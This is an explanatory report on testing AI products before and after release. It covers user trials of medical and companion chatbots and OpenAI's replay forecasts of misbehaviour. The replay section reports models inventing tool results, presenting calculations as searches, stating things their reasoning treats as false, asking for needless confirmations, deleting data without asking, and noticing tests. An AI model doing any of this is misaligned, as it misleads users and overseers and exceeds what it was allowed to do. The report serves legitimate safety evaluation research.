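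During certification, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it, if necessary with a procedure they knew by heart. In line with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it expected them to react within about four seconds. Boeing tested the movement in a simulator but did not simulate the sensor failure that caused it. On the real flights, the sensor's false reading also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

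The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in September 2019 that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing assumed. It recommended that the FAA make Boeing reassess the design, taking into account all the alerts a failure could cause, and have the makers of other airliners check their assumptions too. It also asked the FAA to work with human-factors experts to develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots respond, and to write these methods into its rules.

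A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that, years earlier, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the outcome catastrophic. Testing airline pilots with ordinary training, and giving them the complete failure without warning, would have been much better than relying on either the assumption or the partial simulation.

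### Misuse in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, borrows the idea of reasonably foreseeable misuse from product safety law. The term covers use outside an AI system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Including other systems is useful because software agents increasingly operate products designed for people.

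The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must estimate the risks from intended use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them, and consider how much knowledge and training users are likely to have. They must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds set in advance. The Act does not require these tests to involve naive users, nor does it specify how many people should take part or what share must notice a wrong answer. A provider could probably meet much of what the Act requires with a written list of risks and a benchmark.

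The Act allows, but does not require, providers of the high-risk systems on its list to test them in real-world conditions. A provider who does so must have the test plan approved by the national authority and normally needs informed consent from the participants, who can withdraw at any time. Each test can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

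According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that safety law already covers.

### Drivers under UN Regulation 171

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which governs the approval of cars that steer and control their speed under the driver's supervision, requires manufacturers to prevent over-reliance and take effective measures against foreseeable misuse. According to its introduction, drivers are likely to trust a better system more and supervise it less. Manufacturers must also keep the system's actions controllable, even when it fails, allowing for the driver's reaction time.

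The car has to check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who stops paying attention and eventually halt if the warnings don't work. Manufacturers should not advertise the system with terms that national authorities consider misleading.

To get approval, the manufacturer opens its safety documentation to inspection and submits the car to tests on a track and on public roads. It must also monitor the system after sale. But meeting the regulation's requirements for displays and driver monitoring counts as showing that the manufacturer has avoided over-reliance, so the evidence concerns the car's features more than its drivers' beliefs. The general provisions on misuse do not specify how many ordinary drivers must try the system or what share of them must cope with it.

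According to the regulation's introduction, driver monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road without thinking about it. The drivers who hit an obstacle on Volvo's test track while looking straight at it were in roughly this state. Feature requirements can make such crashes less likely, but staging a failure with naive drivers would test the risk more directly.

### Should AI products face a compulsory user test?

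Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal law requires companies to test general chatbots, coding assistants or AI companions on ordinary users before release. The EU requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, and US government experts have examined some models before launch, but these tests mainly check what the model can do. AI products that count as medical devices are an exception. The maker of a glucose meter with a confusing button may have to watch 15 patients use it. A chatbot company can usually avoid such testing by not presenting its chatbot as a medical product, even if the chatbot answers questions about insulin for millions of people.

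One reason to make the test compulsory is that testing fifteen people per user group would cost an AI company little and reveal many of the common misunderstandings. A legal duty would also protect careful companies from losing time to rivals who skip the test. Outside review is at least as important. From the same study, Opill's maker arrived at 85% and the FDA at 27%. AI companies that study their own users make similar choices about what to count, usually without anyone checking them.

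Opponents can fairly reply that a chatbot has no fixed purpose, so nobody could list all its critical tasks. Research on driver assistance suggests this is a serious problem even for a much narrower product. Westerhuis and colleagues found that general criteria for safe interaction remain too theoretical to apply, while specific ones quickly become numerous and fit only particular situations. Most guidelines for displays in cars don't say what counts as good enough. The researchers also point out that any threshold short of perfect safety is an ethical choice about how much risk to accept.

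The FDA wants validation of the final design, but some AI companies update their models every few weeks. Approval can also be slow. Opill's maker began meeting the FDA about over-the-counter sale in 2015 and got approval eight years later, which left many women without easy access to a better contraceptive. A test of 15 people would also miss rare harms, harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence, and most of what hostile users do. A company could advertise its product as officially tested even though the test had covered only the easy problems.

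These are strong objections to licensing every chatbot, but weaker objections to requiring user tests only for AI products marketed for a particular purpose, such as health advice or companionship for teenagers. A company selling such a product has already said who will use it and for what, so it could list the critical tasks, watch at least 15 people from each user group attempt them, and explain every serious error to a regulator. Federal Register (2026) records that the FDA replaced its draft list of the device types that most needed human-factors review with a policy based on risk. A risk-based policy would also suit AI, because any fixed list of products would soon be out of date.

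A rule requiring user tests before sale does not need a pass mark and need not take years. It should require a new test when an update changes how much people can or will rely on the product, even if the interface stays the same. The regulator should receive the raw results as well as the company's summary.

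## Experiments on how people use AI systems

Researchers have run many user tests of AI systems even without a legal requirement, mostly on models the public was already using. Participants work through a task with an AI system while researchers record what they do with its answers.

### What a model's own score leaves out

AI companies mostly test a model by giving it questions with known answers. This measures how well the model answers once somebody has picked out the relevant facts and written a clear question. A worried person at home has to decide which facts to mention, make sense of the reply and act on it.

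On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on matters such as how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on written cases in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in this test it advised too little urgency in 51.6% of the clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases that people could have handled at home. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argued in response that the format of such tests partly determines their results. On a single case, changing how the model had to give its answer could raise its accuracy from 0% to 100%. Neither Ramaswamy's study nor this one involved patients, so they could not show what a dizzy person would type or whether she would then call an ambulance.

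In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

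| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Users left out important details and often failed to pick out the right suggestion when the conversation contained it. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

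Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient, but these simulated patients did not predict how real people would fail. One likely reason is that simulated people are too alike. *The Average Patient* (2026) found that simulated psychiatric patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total score.

The participants in the British trial were imagining their symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. The models tested date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's. A better model may ask for the details that users leave out, but only another test with people would show whether users then follow its advice.

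Doctors also gained less from using a model than its own score would lead us to expect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to physicians and let half of them use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, and that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

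Later trials have been more encouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. Even then, physicians with AI did not reliably outperform AI alone. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written cases, but in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI made suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient.

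### Planted errors in AI advice

Researchers can stage failures in AI advice, as they do in cars, by planting errors in it.

These experiments don't require an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A company could run such a test before building anything, as carmakers do when they use a hidden driver to simulate automated driving.

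*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, describes an experiment with a real chatbot that doctors could consult if they chose. Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. The other half could see recommendations in which the researchers had planted serious errors for three of the six patients.

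The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. This average understates the effect of each error, because half of the cases contained none. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, those who did consult it lost about 40 points on each flawed case.

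The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also can't show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it, though 20 hours of training clearly did not make people immune to flawed advice. A good product would make far fewer than three errors in six cases. Physicians who noticed one mistake may have become suspicious of the rest of the advice, in which case the trial underestimated how readily they would accept a rare error from a product that had worked well for months.

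The same team later tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing an accuracy rating averaged from three models made by other developers. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

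This is promising, but the traffic light may work less well on real errors than on planted ones. Researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's answers, and other models could probably recognise many of them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and turn the light green. A hospital would want to see the warning tested on the model's real errors before relying on it.

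### How to measure reliance

Makers sometimes ask users how much they trust a product, but over-reliance is a behavior, so *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates it from trust. Someone in a hurry, for example, may accept an answer she does not particularly trust.

Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough either. If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts everything it says will also be right 90% of the time and will look like a good user, although she never catches an error. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed looking only at cases in which the person and the AI disagree and one of them is right. This takes two numbers:

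- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's correct answer.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first keeps that answer although the AI is wrong.

Both should be close to 100%. Someone who accepts everything scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, a research system they built to answer questions about skin disease and cite its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

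Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%, so these physicians were not simply deferring to the machine. The picture changes when the results are split by what they thought of the citations:

| | Physician thought a citation supported CORA | Physician thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
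| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

In this study, physicians who thought that a source backed a wrong answer gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, even though citations are supposed to help people check answers. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported. Some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others, leading physicians both to think the source backed them and to change their minds. A company could find out whether the citations caused the changes by randomly attaching good or poor ones to the same wrong answers.

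This kind of measurement is still fairly new. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found only 22 studies that met its criteria, 20 of which used novices. Attempts to improve reliance had good effects in seven studies and bad effects in five. Most of the studies also asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Researchers need that first answer to calculate the two measures, but giving it makes people think about the problem beforehand, which someone who opens a chatbot first may never do.

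Reliance also changes with practice. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate several effects that a single average would hide. Suppose a doctor correctly diagnoses 70% of her patients unaided. On her first day with a new tool she gets 80% right, so the immediate effect is +10 points. After some months she checks its advice less and gets 74% right, a habituation effect of −6. The overall effect is the sum of the two, +4. If the tool then breaks down and she gets 65% right, her unaided accuracy has fallen by five points.

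Many trials switch the tool on and off at random for individual patients. Once this doctor had adapted, such a trial would compare 74% with 65% and show a benefit of nine points, more than twice the real one. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout and others not at all, while the rest start or stop at different times. This takes longer, but a hospital would learn what happens after the first week and when the system goes down.

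### A month with a chatbot

Emotional dependence on a chatbot cannot appear in a 75-minute session, so OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice), which made nine groups.

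People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, socialised less with other people, and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This does not show that the chatbot made them lonelier, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let each participant decide how long to keep talking after the first five minutes. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked for longer.

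For the same amount of time spent, people who used either voice, including the expressive one, were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, though these advantages faded with heavy use. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot and could not rule out other causes, such as the holidays.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. An average over 183 people could easily hide serious harm to two or three of them, but the result is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive for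 nearly everyone.

The best example for a company that wants to compare designs before launch is a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, that differed in how strongly they tried to form a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity, varying the amount much as a drug trial varies the dose. A representative sample of 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

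In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Four weeks of use did not measurably improve their psychological or social health. A company that tested each version in a single session would have picked a relationship-seeking one and overestimated how much its customers would keep liking it.

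### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers who study malicious misuse can measure whether a model makes harmless people more capable of doing something dangerous, since they can't recruit people who intend to do harm.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on a series of biology tasks that stood in for dangerous work. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

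At the time, such models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, so the trial again shows that a model's test scores can differ greatly from what people achieve with it. The trial does not show that the models were harmless. So few people finished in either group that the models could have more than doubled the chance of success without the trial detecting it. The participants used models from mid-2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Participants also had no reason to continue after the study ended, whereas a determined attacker might spend years.

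### Reading real conversations

Once a product is in use, the company has records of users' conversations, which show how people behave when nobody has given them a task. Having people read them would invade users' privacy, so companies increasingly use a language model instead.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI analyzed more than three million conversations alongside its 28-day trial. The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each of which used a model to answer a narrow question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. They stored only the answers. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had been among the thousand heaviest users on at least one day. Most people used the chatbot in a fairly neutral way, while a small group accounted for a disproportionate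 share of the emotional conversations. The classifiers make mistakes, which the researchers could not correct because no one read the conversations.

The two halves of the project are most useful together, because OpenAI might have concluded from the records alone that voice makes people emotional. In the records, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in written ones. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the written conversations were more emotional. A likely explanation is that customers choose voice when they want to chat, and type when they want help with a task such as a spreadsheet.

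Companies need clinical judgement to assess some conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from different models to serious situations, such as a user with delusions or thoughts of suicide. They found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. The experts agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, so relying on a single clinician would have given noticeably different results.

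OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that rate held among volunteers, a trial with 981 people would have only about an even chance of including at least one such person in a given week. A product with hundreds of millions of weekly users would have hundreds of thousands of them.

### Adding field tests to model tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine these approaches in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for the same tasks. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its maker claims. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave. Field testing examines how people interact with it in regular use. Comparing the levels should help show whether a failure occurs only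 under attack or also in ordinary use.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The scenarios were harmless, with names such as "TV Spoilers" and "Meal Planner". People labelled the resulting conversations, and the testers answered questionnaires about their experience.

NIST envisions field tests with several thousand people over several sessions, some of them in a control group, to find out how often an application helps or harms people and which people it affects. That would be a much better test than most AI products get now. But the pilot was small and voluntary, and NIST was still working out how to express the uncertainty in its scores. Until it does, nobody can tell whether one application is safer than another or only scored better by chance. In September 2026, NIST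 published a manual for planning similar evaluations, which a company could use on its own product.

### Could companies have learned this before launch?

Most of these studies came after launch, but usually not because they had to.

| Study | What people used | Could it have run before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Public chatbots | Yes, with the same invented cases |
| Qazi and colleagues, both trials | Public versions of ChatGPT, with planted errors | Yes |
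| Chanda and colleagues | A system built for research | It did not depend on a launch |
| Fang and colleagues | A public model, partly with modified voices | Yes, but with few very heavy users |
| Kirk and colleagues | Modified versions built for the study | It tested versions that nobody had released |
| Hong and colleagues | Public models without safety classifiers | Yes |
| Phang and colleagues | ChatGPT in everyday use | No, except on a small scale in a limited release |
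| Clinicians' review at OpenAI | Answers from new and older models | Yes for the quality of answers, no for how common such crises are |
| ARIA pilot | Applications that their makers submitted | Yes |

The experiments would have worked just as well on an unreleased model, because the researchers supplied the participants and the tasks. Only the estimates of what people do unprompted, and how often they do it, required a product in wide use.

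These studies take less time than their publication dates suggest. The 44 physicians in Pakistan spent 55 hours in total on their cases, and a company with a list of willing doctors could repeat that in a week. The team reused the design on a newer model within a year. Companies do not need to repeat a month-long trial for every update, because people's habits, such as leaving out symptoms or trusting a citation, probably change more slowly than the models do. Companies that update a model every few weeks may still object that they can't wait, since the model could be out of date before the trial ends, but what the trial shows about those habits would probably still apply to the next version.

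Some harms take too long to appear in a study done before launch. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a companion service, about a year apart, and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being. Companies are unlikely to delay a product for a year to look for such effects, so studies of this length will have to continue after launch.

Paying participants creates a more serious problem. In the 28-day trial, people used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day when the minimum was five, so many of them were evidently doing what they were paid for. Real heavy users behave very differently, but they are also difficult to study. Only 37% of the Character.AI users answered the second survey, and those who had been harmed may have been more or less likely than others to drop out. By contrast, 89% of participants finished the month-long British trial. Paying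 people is therefore a reasonable way to compare two versions of a product, since both groups get the same payment, but a poor way to predict how many customers will become dependent. A company could improve such trials by recruiting some participants from its own heaviest users.

Ethics boards also rule out the most dangerous experiments. No board would let researchers give an untested chatbot to suicidal teenagers, so the people at greatest risk may be missing from the evidence. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using fictional patients, so that a wrong diagnosis hurts nobody, or by having clinicians judge the answers a model would give to someone in crisis. They can also study milder versions of a harm under supervision. Kirk and colleagues, for example, obtained ethical approval to expose people to a chatbot designed to make them attached to it, and monitored their welfare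 throughout.

If an experiment is too dangerous to run on a few hundred informed volunteers with clinicians on call, it is hard to see why a company should release the same product straight to millions of people who have not agreed to any experiment and whom nobody is monitoring.

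## Replaying past conversations and simulating users

A company that updates its models every few weeks can't recruit a thousand volunteers for each update. But if it already runs a chatbot, it has millions of old conversations, and it can have the new model answer them before launch. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Nobody acts on the new answers, so a bad answer can't hurt anyone.

Replay measures how the model responds to misuse. The model's replies partly determine what happens when someone asks for help with a fraud or starts treating a chatbot as their only friend.

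### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
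4. For each kind on the list, a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) counts how often it occurs in the new answers. That rate is the forecast.
5. After launch, the same graders check real conversations, and the company compares the results with its forecast.

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to plan a trip, then to look up a train time, and then complained that the time was wrong. If the sample contains the train request, the new model receives the trip plan and that request, but not the old answer or the complaint. It writes its own answer, and a grader checks whether it falsely claims to have consulted a timetable.

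OpenAI's older launch test, Challenging Prompts, uses real requests that earlier models handled badly. It measures how well a model handles hard cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of the hard prompts about hate, but graders found hateful content in only 0.038% of its answers to real users.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones as tests, but it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests.

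### How well it predicted GPT-5.4

The main trial was of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI launched in March 2026. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or help with crimes, and most of the other nine involved some form of dishonesty. The researchers also made forecasts for earlier models after the fact. In total they used about 1.3 million conversations.

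The results for GPT-5.4 varied a good deal, as these six categories show. The rates are per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
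| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was very accurate. The rate tripled, and a company that knew only the old rate would have had no warning. Encouragement of emotional reliance also rose about two and a half times, but its forecast was slightly below the old rate. That forecast would have falsely reassured a company worried about users becoming dependent.

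The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. It had tripled since the previous model, but anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly gone.

Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold across releases, so the method would typically estimate a true rate of 10 in 100,000 as about 15 or 7.

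Replay was also good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. When the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven of 13 for the older test, Challenging Prompts. These 13 cases come from three launches and seven kinds of forbidden content, and only four concern GPT-5.4. Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. When smaller changes are included, replay's lead shrinks to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

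But a company doesn't know in advance which rates will change a lot, so the fairer comparison covers all 20 categories. Replay's average score was slightly worse than that of the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66), although Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would do better. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold but only three of the nine whose rates changed less.

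This result is less damaging than it sounds, because assuming no change is hard to beat when little changes, but a company can't use that assumption to predict a rise. Still, with occasional errors as large as 21-fold, a company can't be sure that a predicted rise is real.

The team registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March, before the launch. It then improved the software and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The published forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI did not have them when it launched the model. The forecasts it did have did not beat Challenging Prompts or the assumption of no change by a statistically significant margin. To its credit, the team reported all of this, as well as two errors that had made its method look better than it was, which it found and corrected after seeing the results.

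### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can be wrong because users' requests have changed since the sample was taken, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations with users. The requests hadn't changed, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source, and with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

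This is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will want. But GPT-5.4 was a modest advance on the previous model, and people probably used the two similarly. The error from changed requests, small here, may be larger for a product that can do something new.

Replay can find new faults as well as measure known ones. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later test on a simulated launch of that model showed that the automated search would have found it. This is only one success, and the fault was fairly common. OpenAI could not expect to measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages in its experiments. A replay of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a fault that occurs once in ten million, yet a service that answers a billion messages a day would produce it 100 times a day.

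Software agents are harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other computers, and the files have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses.

The company tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. It gave the model that imitates the tools a copy of the code from the time, a record of the original session, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model was then shown a real and a simulated session and had to choose the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these resources.

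OpenAI now uses replay for its launches. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that unsafe replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Replayed coding sessions indicated that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without asking, more often than its predecessor. OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when its employees used the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next major model had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

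The fifth step has proved harder to keep up. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its software so much that it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, and readers have to take them on trust. OpenAI has promised to make such checks a priority.

### Replay without private data

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations.

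Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three newer models. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although the conversations predate that fault by more than a year. But the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour, mostly involving tools and longer tasks, than for the rest, as one would expect when two-thirds of the sampled chats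 contain at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages elaborate invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Replaying WildChat prompts may therefore reveal something about serious misbehaviour too. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest the rankings may match because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as invented facts. They also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

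Replaying publicly available conversations is good enough for a university or a regulator to spot large differences between chatbots, but it would be a poor basis for approving an agent that can spend money or delete files.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Replay can count only failures that occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed mainly at Anthropic, for predicting failures that have not occurred yet by measuring how close each request comes to causing one.

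A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request might get a harmful answer three times out of 1,000 and a safe one the rest of the time. The request's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, here 0.003. Measuring this probability reveals a risk that a tester who sends the request only once will almost certainly miss.

The more requests a model receives, the higher the elicitation probability of the worst one is likely to be. To extrapolate this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of requests that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of record highs and lows, suggests that for the highest scores the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

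log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer requests reach higher scores. Now let Q be the score that only one request in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so:

log(1/n) = aQ + b

Since log(1/n) is the same as −log n, solving for Q gives:

Q = −(log n + b)/a

In this last formula, Jones and colleagues print log n − b, which has the wrong sign. The score Q converts back to a probability as p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

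Suppose a company tests 1,000 requests. The worst has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tenth worst 0.1%. So about one request in 1,000 reaches a score of −1.53, and one in 100 reaches −1.93. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. (The researchers fit their line to the ten highest scores, which makes it less sensitive to a single odd request.) For 100,000 requests, log n is 11.51, so Q = −(11.51 − 15.58)/(−5.68) = −0.72, and p is about 13%.

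| Number of requests | Score Q | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
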